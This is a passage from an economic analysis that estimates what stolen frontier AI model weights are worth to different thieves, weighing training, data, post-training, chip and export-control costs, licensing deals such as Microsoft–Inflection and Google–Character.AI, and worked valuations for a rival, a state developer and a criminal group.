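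A thief may not avoid all of these staff costs. A rival with 500 researchers would keep them after stealing a model, because it would need them for the next one. The theft would save some months of their time, which they could spend on other work. A rival without such a team could avoid hiring one, but would then have few people able to adapt or fix the model. Cottier and colleagues also left operations and data-centre employees out of their staff costs, though a thief would need such employees to sell access to the model.

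### Training text at $3.85 an hour

Of all the costs that C leaves out, training text has by far the largest estimate. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, worked out what it would cost to hire people to write the text behind 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, which is a slow typing speed with no pauses for thought. For pay, they used $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

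$3.85 ÷ 1,800 words an hour ≈ $2.14 per thousand words

At $150 for a 70,000-word novel, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. For every model studied, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4, which implies roughly $12 billion for the text if training cost $40 million. It was about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, partly because DeepSeek trained the model cheaply.

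Kandpal and Raffel chose low figures on purpose. Their method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, though the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. But it ignores quality, so it prices a thousand words of spam the same as a thousand words of a chemistry textbook. Developers throw away much of the text they scrape, and some of what they keep would not be worth even $2.14 per thousand words to write again.

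Nobody has spent these billions. People wrote the text over many years for their own reasons, and developers copied most of it from the public web at almost no cost. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers *should* pay, and their estimate of what writers are owed is deliberately conservative. They also give opposing arguments. A software engineer who learns something from a blog post doesn't owe its author a share of a later pay rise, and compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train models. By their estimate, paying for the text would cost eight of ten developers more than 10% of their yearly revenue, and three of them more than all of it.

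The $12 billion figure is presented as the cost of replacing the training data, based on hiring people to write several trillion words. But the cheapest way to get an equally useful dataset is to scrape the web again. No rival would have paid $12 billion, so the figure can't justify a higher minimum value for GPT-4's weights.

A rival that steals the weights does avoid the work of collecting and filtering the text, plus the cost of any text that has become harder to get. Kandpal and Raffel note that more and more website owners ask AI developers not to scrape their sites, so a latecomer could have to pay for text that the leaders got for free. They also cite evidence that scrapers routinely ignore these requests, and a company prepared to steal weights would probably ignore them too.

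### Licences, experts and practice tasks

Developers pay for some data. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Before listing its shares that year, Reddit disclosed that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years.

The News Corp deal, at $50 million a year, isn't really comparable to the $40 million amortised cost of GPT-4's final run, because the licence covers all of OpenAI's models and also lets ChatGPT display current articles in its answers. A thief who copies the weights gets whatever the model learned from old articles, but no right to show people new ones.

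Commissioned work is closer to a true cost of the model, because developers actually pay for it. They hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write example answers, compare the model's attempts and write marking schemes. Mercor, a company that recruits these specialists, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day across all its clients, at an average of about $85 an hour. That hourly rate is 22 times the wage in Kandpal and Raffel's calculation.

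Developers also buy or build environments for training AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software. An environment might consist of a working copy of an online shop, a set of tasks such as processing a refund, and a program that checks whether the model did them correctly. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Even half that amount, if spent, would match the cost of Grok 4's entire training run.

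Expert work and environments are the data costs most worth adding to C when the thief is a rival. A rival can't scrape them from the web, so it would have to buy something similar to reach the same ability without stealing the weights. It might pay less than the original developer did, because training on answers from that developer's model could provide part of the benefit. One set of environments, like most experiments, helps several models, so its full price overstates what a thief saves by stealing one model.

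### The bill for pirated books

The largest known payment connected with training data is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay to settle a class action by authors and publishers over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 titles. *The Rio Times* reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. News Corp stands to receive some of the money. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors cites a note in News Corp's quarterly report that its book publisher, HarperCollins, belongs to the class.

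The settlement is about three times the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, so including it would greatly increase any development cost. There are good reasons to leave it out. In June 2025 the judge in the case had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies. Anthropic therefore faced liability for how it got the books, and it could have got them another way. According to the same ruling, the company later spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books.

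A rival that wanted the same books could buy and scan them from the start, so stolen weights save it the price of the books and the scanning, not the $1.5 billion settlement. The settlement is a clear case of the unusual costs that valuers leave out.

The settlement matters to a rival that would otherwise have used pirated books itself, because stealing a finished model spares it a lawsuit over them. But the rival would then face other liabilities for using a stolen trade secret. A criminal group that expects never to appear in court saves no legal costs by stealing the model.

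### Does C include post-training?

Training cost estimates differ in whether they include post-training. For the models they studied in most depth, Cottier and colleagues counted fine-tuning with experiments rather than the final training run, so the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 excludes it. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 includes post-training, which accounts for only $10,000, or 0.2% of the total. Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4 covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

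These differences hardly mattered when post-training used little computing, but they matter now that reinforcement learning uses much more. The model has to write many attempts at each problem, often thousands of words each, so that the training program can separate the better ones from the worse.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the best-known price tag for this stage. In a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported 147,000 chip-hours on H800s:

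147,000 H800-hours × $2 = $294,000

About $202,000 of this paid for R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Another $10,000 paid for creating fine-tuning examples, and $82,000 for R1 itself. Many news reports presented the total as the cost of building the model.

But DeepSeek didn't start from nothing. It started from the base model of V3, on which it had already spent $5.566 million by its own accounting. Adding the two gives:

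$5.566 million + $0.294 million = $5.86 million

The post-training was therefore about 5% of the computing cost of the final weights. DeepSeek had also tested its methods on a smaller model with different chips, which the $294,000 leaves out along with salaries. The same file of weights thus has a published cost of either $294,000 or nearly $6 million, depending on where one starts counting, and a thief's gain from copying it would have been the same either way. (It was zero, since DeepSeek let anyone download R1.)

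Other developers have reported similar sums. MiniMax put the cost of reinforcement learning for its M1 model, released in June 2025, at about $535,000, again starting from a model it had already trained. Spending on post-training has also kept growing relative to pre-training. DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost for V3.2, released in December 2025, compared with 0.2% for V3 a year earlier.

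xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". If that means the two stages cost about the same, post-training accounted for about $245 million of the $490 million, more than 800 times the figure for R1. The even split is an assumption, but Grok 4 is the most recent basis for a frontier estimate because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish a cost for this stage. Applying R1's 5% share to one of their 2026 models would probably give an estimate that is much too low.

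Of the costs C can omit, post-training most clearly supports treating C as a floor. A thief who copies the finished weights gets the full effect of post-training, and a rival that was about to do the same work can skip it. Where C leaves post-training out, such a rival saves more on computing than C.

Other thieves get less from post-training. Part of it teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a criminal who wants help with those requests would rather have a copy without that training. A thief who needs only one specialised skill may be able to add it to a free model. Sacra notes that Composer 2.5, a model sold by the coding company Cursor, is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. For a thief with good engineers and a narrow purpose, the alternative to stealing a finished model is to pay for that extra training.

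### What the weights leave out

A copied weights file contains the result of training but almost none of the inputs. Models memorise some passages of their training text, but nobody can recover the whole dataset from the weights. The file also lacks the code that coordinated tens of thousands of chips, the filters used to select web pages, the experts' marking schemes and the practice environments. Some of these are on the same company's computers and a thief might take them too, but each would be a separate theft with its own value.

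Know-how is even harder to copy. Researchers learn which problems appear only at large scale, which promising ideas have already failed, and what to do when a run starts to go wrong. Meta's hiring gives some idea of what this knowledge is worth. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. Meta already had its own models and could download other companies' models for free, so it must have wanted something that weights could not provide.

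Stolen weights can still help a thief build its next model. The thief can also train them further, as Cursor did with a model it obtained legitimately, but Cursor has its own engineers and programming data. A thief with neither can use the model as it is and make small changes to it. A rival that has both could already build models before the theft.

A developer's spending on people and tools pays for both the current model and the ability to make a better one, but a thief who copies the weights gets only the current model. Some of the $1.7 billion that Anthropic spent on staff between July and September went to models it had not yet finished, and a copy of its best released weights taken on 30 September would have contained none of that work.

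## Chips and data centres

The machines that train a frontier model cost far more than the published training cost, C, because C includes the hardware's cost only for the part of its life that the run uses up. A thief who owns suitable chips or can rent them would save roughly that portion of the hardware's cost by stealing the weights. A thief who would first have to buy the chips and build a data centre for them might save much more. Some buyers cannot get enough chips at any listed price, so a dollar estimate of what they would save means little.

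### The price of a run and the price of the machines

The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, and the final run cost $40 million by the amortised method:

$40 million ÷ $800 million = 5%

The share is small because chips stay useful much longer than a training run lasts. By the researchers' formula, new hardware loses about 8% of its value in 90 days. Two-year-old hardware has lost nearly half its value, so the same 90 days use up only about 4% of the original price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that purchase prices are generally 10 to 100 times amortised costs.

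A chip also needs a building, cooling and a power supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. No known training run has used a site that large for months, but the estimate is useful because it includes much that C leaves out, such as land, construction and the cost of capital. Spread over the life of the equipment, the total comes to $8.5 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's account of its method. A 90-day run that took up the whole site would therefore cost:

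$8.5 billion × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.1 billion

That figure is right for a company that has other work for the site before and after the run. It is also roughly right for a company that rents, although the rent would include the landlord's profit. The figure depends on how long the servers last. If they wear out or become outdated after three years, the yearly cost is about $13 billion and the run costs $3.2 billion. If they last seven years, the run costs $1.7 billion.

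The full $38 billion is the right figure only for someone who must build a site for a single run and can neither use nor sell it afterwards. Few companies are in that position while chips are scarce, because others would take over the site. A government programme that has to keep its data centre secret is closer to that position. The purchase price also matters to anyone who has to raise the money first. A start-up that could not borrow $800 million could not have bought GPT-4's cluster, even though the training run used up only a twentieth of the cluster's value.

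If a rival's data centre would otherwise stand idle, cancelling the training run would save only the running costs, which are about $220 million for the 90 days. Idle chips are rare at the moment. Anthropic, for example, was paying a premium for short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026.

### Buyers who cannot get the chips

All of these figures assume that somebody will sell or rent to the buyer. For Chinese developers, that depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau has decided case by case whether exporters may send China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It presumes refusal for anything stronger. Exporters must also certify that their total shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half of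 what American customers have received.

Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government has told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, but H200s ordered by Chinese customers have to stay in China. A company that followed both rules could not use the H200s it ordered. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

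Many Chinese developers got around the shortage by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the receiving data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned buyers.

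"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip speed. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek-V3's final run would take about five months on 760 chips of that speed. Grok 4's would take 37 years.

A chip research firm estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). But supplies seem to be tightening. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, and finds that renting abroad and buying permitted chips are both becoming harder.

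Chinese chips fill only part of the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the country's largest AI chip developer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei cannot meet demand even from Chinese customers, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its chips abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States allowed three million H200s to go to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until at least 2028.

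### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips are probably inside. The estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C does about 76% as much computing as an H100, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

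That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, these chips would match about 690,000 H100s, or around three-fifths of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger also gives a rough idea of how much more a buyer without Nvidia chips has to pay. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data-centre database, puts the site's cost at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts:

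$6.4 billion ÷ 81,000 ≈ $79,000 per H100-equivalent

The American one-gigawatt site in Epoch's model has racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. If a rack draws about 130 kilowatts, the site has room for about 550,000 chips, each worth 2.5 H100s:

$38 billion ÷ 1.38 million ≈ $27,500 per H100-equivalent

By Epoch's estimates, the same computing capacity costs nearly three times as much at Horinger as at the American site. Epoch appears to have multiplied each site's power by a standard rate, since its cost works out at about $38 million per megawatt for the American site and at every stage of Horinger's construction, so the estimate is not evidence of what Huawei paid. The gap comes entirely from Huawei's chips doing less computing per megawatt. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of buildings at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the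 United States, but that difference saves only about a tenth of the total.

The gap carries over to the price of a training run. At $8.5 million per megawatt a year, with the chips busy around the clock, an hour of one H100's computing costs about $0.70 at the American site and $2.04 at Horinger. For the 246 million H100-hours that Grok 4 took, that comes to:

246 million × $0.70 ≈ $170 million

246 million × $2.04 ≈ $500 million

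An American rival with new chips could repeat the run for about a third of its published cost. A developer confined to Huawei's chips would save nothing, and would probably have to spend more than $500 million. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train on domestic chips if they must. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

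### Waiting

Suppose the developer has the money and can use all of Horinger. Repeating Grok 4's run would take:

246 million ÷ 81,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 127 days

Colossus 2 could train Grok 4 in nine days. But Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the computing used to train frontier models has been growing fivefold a year. A run five times as large would take 45 days on Colossus 2 and almost 21 months on Horinger.

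Building more capacity is slow as well. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI expects another building, already complete, to open in December 2026 and the next in February 2028. It estimates that a building usually takes about two years to go from the start of its shell to full operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the record will grow nearly elevenfold in two years, so a site designed to match today's largest would open with less than a tenth of the record capacity.

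A 21-month run is hardly worth starting, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. This developer's realistic alternative to theft is to wait for a free model that is just as good. Waiting costs no money, but the developer goes without the model in the meantime. If having it would be worth $100 million a month more than using the best free model, and a free equal arrives after four months, the stolen weights are worth:

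4 × $100 million = $400 million

That calculation does not include C, and the answer depends only on how long the wait is and what each month is worth. A month could be worth a great deal to a military programme or to a company trying to win customers before its competitors do.

The shortage matters much less for abilities that are no longer new. Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 on Epoch's index, took about 1/86 as much computing to train. Horinger could do that much computing in about a day and a half if its chips worked as efficiently as those that trained Grok 4. Chinese developers can also use more than one site, and they have found ways to get good results from fewer chips. A lack of chips therefore raises the cost of replacing a model mainly while that model is near the frontier.

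### Running a stolen copy

The same shortage limits what a thief can do with the weights, and how severe the limit is depends on how many people will use the model.

Take a model with a trillion weights that needed as much training as Grok 4. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need:

246 million H100-hours ÷ (90 × 24) hours ≈ 114,000 H100s

To run the model, a thief has to fit two terabytes of weights into the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so this takes at least 25 chips. Four standard eight-chip servers, 32 chips in all, leave some memory for users' conversations and are enough for a small team. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would roughly halve the number of chips needed.

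With millions of users, the amount of text matters more than the size of the file. Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token it generates, as many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Each of those weights takes about two operations. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so assume they reach 10% of the H100's rated speed:

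0.10 × 989 trillion ÷ 200 billion ≈ 500 tokens per second per chip

Ten million people who each get 5,000 tokens of answers a day need about 580,000 tokens a second on average. To handle twice that at busy times, the thief needs about 2,300 chips. If the same people use the model as an agent that generates 200,000 tokens a day for each person, the thief needs 40 times as many chips.

| Task | H100s needed | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
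|---|---|---|
| Train the model in 90 days | 114,000 | $490 million for the run |
| Run it for a small team | 32 | $0.6 million a year |
| Answer questions for ten million people | 2,300 | $41 million a year |
| Run agents for ten million people | 93,000 | $1.6 billion a year |

These numbers leave out the computation needed to process users' prompts, and better software or a different design could change them severalfold. Such changes would still be far too small to close the gap between training the model and running it for a small team. An intelligence agency or research group that wants one working copy needs about 1/3,600 as many chips as training would take. Eight B300s have enough memory for all two terabytes of weights, so a single black-market rack, at $2.8 million, would be enough. Such a group could easily afford that, even if it could never assemble the 114,000 chips needed for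 training.

Export rules also restrict running models less than training them. A foreign data centre with 760 H100s, the most it could provide to Chinese companies without triggering the November rule, could run a model that answers questions for about three million people. AIAIAI.FYI reports an expectation that Chinese developers will train at home and run their models overseas. A thief would still need a data centre operator who doesn't ask where the model came from, or doesn't find out.

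A company that wants to sell agents to ten million customers is much worse placed, because it would need more computing power than all of Horinger provides, and the chips serving customers couldn't be used to train its next model. A free model may also make better use of scarce chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running frontier models at once, or billions running efficient open models. The chip shortage makes the stolen model hard to replace, but it also keeps such a company from earning much with the copy.

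## What models have sold for, and a worked valuation

No developer is known to have sold a frontier model's weights separately from other assets. The closest comparison is a type of deal that became common in 2024, in which a large technology company pays to license an AI start-up's models and hires its founders and researchers. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up keeps its weights, as it would after a theft, and can license them to others. But because the buyer also gets the people, it is hard to tell how much of the price was for the models.

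### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the 70 employees of Inflection AI, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi. Microsoft agreed to pay $620 million to license Inflection's models and about $30 million for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) confirms the licence and the waiver. The regulator removed the sums from the published version, so the $650 million total comes from press reports.

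Inflection's models were cheap to train. The company announced in November 2023 that Inflection-2 had taken about 10^25 operations on 5,000 H100s. At 40% of the chip's rated speed and $2 per chip-hour, that comes to:

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 989 trillion × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours ≈ $14 million

Inflection's newest model at the time of the deal was Inflection-2.5, which Inflection said had taken 40% as much computing as GPT-4. Inflection can't have known GPT-4's total exactly, but 40% of the usual $78 million estimate of GPT-4's training cost is $31 million. The licence fee was 20 to 44 times the cost of the final training run.

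Taken at face value, that strongly supports a floor. But Microsoft told the regulator that it took the licence so its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, and that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users. Microsoft had a motive to play down the licence, because it was arguing that it had not bought a business. The regulator rejected that argument, but it considered the staff even more important than Microsoft had. It concluded that intellectual property in this field is unlikely to keep its value unless an expert team keeps developing the products.

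The regulator also found that none of the potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's model could name a feature that made it more attractive than established competitors' models. Microsoft was already using OpenAI's models throughout its products, so replacing what Inflection-2.5 could do would have cost it very little.

The payouts to Inflection's investors may explain the price better. Investors in its first big funding round got back 1.5 times their money, and those in a later $1.3 billion round got 1.1 times theirs, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. Returns so close to the original stake look like a settlement that lets investors leave without a loss. The later round's investors alone would have been due $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid, so the rest must have come from elsewhere, perhaps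 from Inflection's unspent cash. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* notes that the same investors had valued the company at $4 billion a year earlier.

### Google and Character.AI

In August 2024, Google made a deal with Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional and historical characters. The figures for this deal are better because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had to account for them. Alphabet (2024) disclosed in a quarterly report that it paid $2.7 billion in cash and cancelled its convertible instruments, investments that the holder can turn into shares. In return, it received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's current language model technology and hired some of the staff.

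Alphabet recorded $413 million of intangible assets from the deal and $2.73 billion of goodwill, which is the part of a price that accountants can't assign to any identifiable asset. US accounting rules put the value of a hired team into goodwill. The identifiable share of the total was:

$413 million ÷ ($413 million + $2,730 million) ≈ 13%

So by Alphabet's accounts, the technology made up at most about an eighth of what it bought, including any code and methods that came with the weights. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that about 30 colleagues went with the two founders. If the goodwill was all for these people, it comes to about $85 million each.

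Most of Google's payment was probably for Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI co-founder who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Futurism cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that many people saw his return to Google as the main reason for the payment. Character.AI's later chief executive, Karandeep Anand, disagrees. In themediabrain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, he called it "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal" to help Google improve its Gemini models. Anand runs the company that Shazeer left, so he has a reason to prefer this account. Even if he is right, a deal to improve Gemini would make the methods at least as important as the weights.

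The price may also include a premium for closing the deal quickly and with little scrutiny. Fortune (2025) reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a formal merger review.

Nobody has published the training cost of the model that Google licensed. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, Shazeer said that an earlier model, which Character.AI was serving at the time, had cost about $2 million in computing to train the year before. He thought the company could repeat the run for $500,000. The licensed model must have cost more, but Character.AI had reportedly raised less than $200 million from investors in total. Even if it had spent all of that on one run, the $413 million would still be twice the cost.

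This is better evidence for a floor than the headline price, because it leaves out the staff. It shows that a willing, well-funded buyer valued the licensed technology at more than it had cost. It is less clear that the weights account for much of that value, because Character.AI kept its own copy and soon had little use for it. When the deal was announced, the company said that many more pre-trained models had become available and that it would use them more (quoted in Willison, 2024). Futurism reported that a year later the company relied more than ever on free models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama.

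Shazeer, the man Google paid for, left for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months after the deal, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

### Deals without the staff

Most similar deals have the same problem. In August 2024 Amazon licensed models from the robotics start-up Covariant and hired its co-founders, as Entrepreneur reported. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding-tool maker Windsurf, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers.

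Apple's agreement with Google is more useful because it did not involve hiring anyone. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion weights, which would run on Apple's own servers. The two companies announced a multi-year agreement in January 2026. At the reported price, about six months of payments would equal the cost of Grok 4's whole training run.

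Weights can be worth more than C to a customer like Apple. But Apple can put the model on more than two billion devices, which hardly any thief could do. Its payment presumably also covers new versions and technical help, which don't come with a stolen copy.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of an expensive training run that produced weights with a short commercial life. The run cost roughly $390 million, based on Epoch AI's inputs. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 and charged outside developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Forty-six days later, it released GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8. At the same time, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks for much less money.

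GPT-4.5 was available through the API for about four and a half months. To earn back $390 million from output alone, OpenAI would have had to sell:

$390 million ÷ $150 per million tokens = 2.6 trillion tokens

That is about 19 billion tokens a day, or $2.8 million, before the cost of running the model. OpenAI has not published the model's sales, but it is unlikely to have withdrawn a product that was earning that much after costs. ChatGPT subscribers kept GPT-4.5 for longer, and OpenAI's researchers learned from training it. A thief who copied the weights on the day of release would not have gained those subscribers or what the researchers learned. Within seven weeks, the thief would have been competing with a model that was as good for most jobs at about a twentieth of the price.

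GPT-4.5 also shows how a model can have a high C but a low value. It was expensive to train partly because it was very large, and a larger model needs more computing for every answer. Its size therefore raised both C and the cost of using the weights, which reduced what anyone could gain from them.

### What a share price measures

It would be just as wrong to infer the value of the weights from the value of the company that owns them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. On 30 November, the day its chief executive announced that the company would postpone training its next model, they rose 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's existing models became no more capable that day, but a 15.9% rise on the $965 billion at which investors had valued it in May is about $153 billion, more than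 300 times what Grok 4 cost to train.

A share price covers everything a company has and everything investors expect it to earn. For Anthropic, that includes $131 billion of cash even before the offering, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), as well as customers, staff and computing contracts. Above all, it includes expected profits from models that do not exist yet. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and a thief with today's weights would have only one early input to that plan.

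A rough calculation shows how little of the company's value could belong to one model. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If serving customers took a third of its computing bill, or $3.3 billion, then $13.7 billion was left. Anthropic releases a new model about every eight weeks, so the newest one could account for at most:

$13.7 billion × 8 ÷ 13 ≈ $8.4 billion

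That sum is less than 1% of $965 billion, even though it counts every sale, including those of older models, as the newest model's. But it is far more than any published training cost, so the best weights may well be worth many times C to their owner. A thief without Anthropic's customers and data centres could collect only a small part of the $8.4 billion.

### A month's delay to protect the weights

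Developers' spending on security is another clue to how much they think they could lose from theft. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights. The company warned that such safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026).

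The postponement Amodei announced on 30 November may be separate, since it moved a start date from November to January. It will last at least six weeks, and he said it was meant to improve the security of the weights and alignment. More than 100 technical employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

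Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $500 million in profit, and the safeguards reduce the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. A developer that accepts this trade is acting as if a theft would cost it at least:

$500 million ÷ 0.10 = $5 billion

Both inputs are invented, because Anthropic has published neither. With real ones, the answer would still include much more than the resale value of the weights. It would include lawsuits, customers who leave, ground lost to whichever competitor ends up with the copy, and harm to the public, which Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider. The same safeguards will also protect later models, so the month's delay helps protect several sets of weights. Anthropic accepted the delay before it had started to train the model in question, when there were no weights yet to sell.

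### Three thieves and one model

A hypothetical model's final training run cost $500 million, about the same as Grok 4's, and was part of a research programme that cost $5 billion, like OpenAI's in 2024. Somebody copies the weights on the day of release, when no other model is as good.

As before, a stolen copy can be worth no more than the extra gain it brings until a free model catches up, U − U′, or than the cost of training an equal, A:

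V ≤ min(U − U′, A)

Here A includes both the money and the gain that the thief misses while its own model is training. The table gives the assumptions.

| | Well-funded rival | State-backed developer | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Sells access, with sales of $2 billion a month | Helps 40,000 staff who cost $100,000 a year each | Breaks into companies and extorts them |
| Gain over the best free model | Sales rise 15%, and a third of the rise goes on running the model and hiding its origin | Staff get 10% more done | Ten more victims over four months, at $200,000 each |
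| Months until a free model is as good | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chips | Enough to train and serve the model | 20,000 H100s or equivalent | 32 rented H100s |
| Training an equal model | $800 million and three months | 17 months on all its chips | Impossible |

**The rival.** Its extra gain is $200 million a month:

U − U′ = $2 billion × 15% × 2/3 × 4 = $800 million

To train an equal model, the rival would pay $500 million for the final run, the same as the owner. By the median multiplier of 2.2, about $600 million of the owner's other research was for this model. The rival has hired people who already know half of what those experiments taught, so it would have to spend $300 million. It would also miss three months of extra gain:

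A = $500 million + $300 million + 3 × $200 million = $1.4 billion

The weights are worth up to $800 million to the rival, which is more than C. This limit depends most on the assumed rise in sales. The weights would be worth at most $267 million if sales rose only 5%, and at most $1.6 billion if they rose 30%. The limit is below C if sales rise by less than about 9.4%.

Timing matters almost as much. A rival whose own next model is due in two months gains at most $400 million. Amodei estimates the American lead over Chinese models at up to a year. If no free model caught up for that long, the extra gain would be $2.4 billion, but the rival would then do better to train its own model, so the limit would be $1.4 billion.

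The $5 billion programme has no effect on the result. If the rival had to repeat all of it, A would rise to $5.6 billion, but the weights would still be worth at most $800 million. Better methods could lower that limit. If they let the rival train an equally good model for $50 million without new experiments, A and the limit would both be $650 million.

**The state-backed developer.** It uses the model for secret work and does not sell access:

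U − U′ = 40,000 × $100,000 × 10% × 4/12 ≈ $133 million

If each person's agents generate two million tokens a day, the developer needs about 3,700 chips to run the model at busy times, and it has that many to spare. Training an equally capable model isn't practical, because a free one would be available more than a year before the developer finished. A therefore doesn't limit the value of the weights, which are worth up to $133 million, or 27% of C.

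That assumes the government refuses to send its work to a foreign company's servers. If it would buy access through front companies, four months of the same use would cost about $51 million even at ten times the average price of closed models, so the weights would be worth no more than that.

The most important assumption is what a government would pay for an advantage that has no market price. If a four-month lead in finding flaws in other countries' software were worth another $1 billion to it, the limit would rise to $1.13 billion, more than twice C. Most of the estimate for this thief is therefore an assumed $1 billion, and nobody outside the government could say whether that is too high or too low.

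**The criminal group.** It would need much the same chips to run a free model, so the running costs roughly cancel out:

U − U′ = 10 × $200,000 = $2 million

That is 0.4% of C. If the stolen model brought in 40 extra victims instead of ten, the gain would be $8 million, still under 2% of C.

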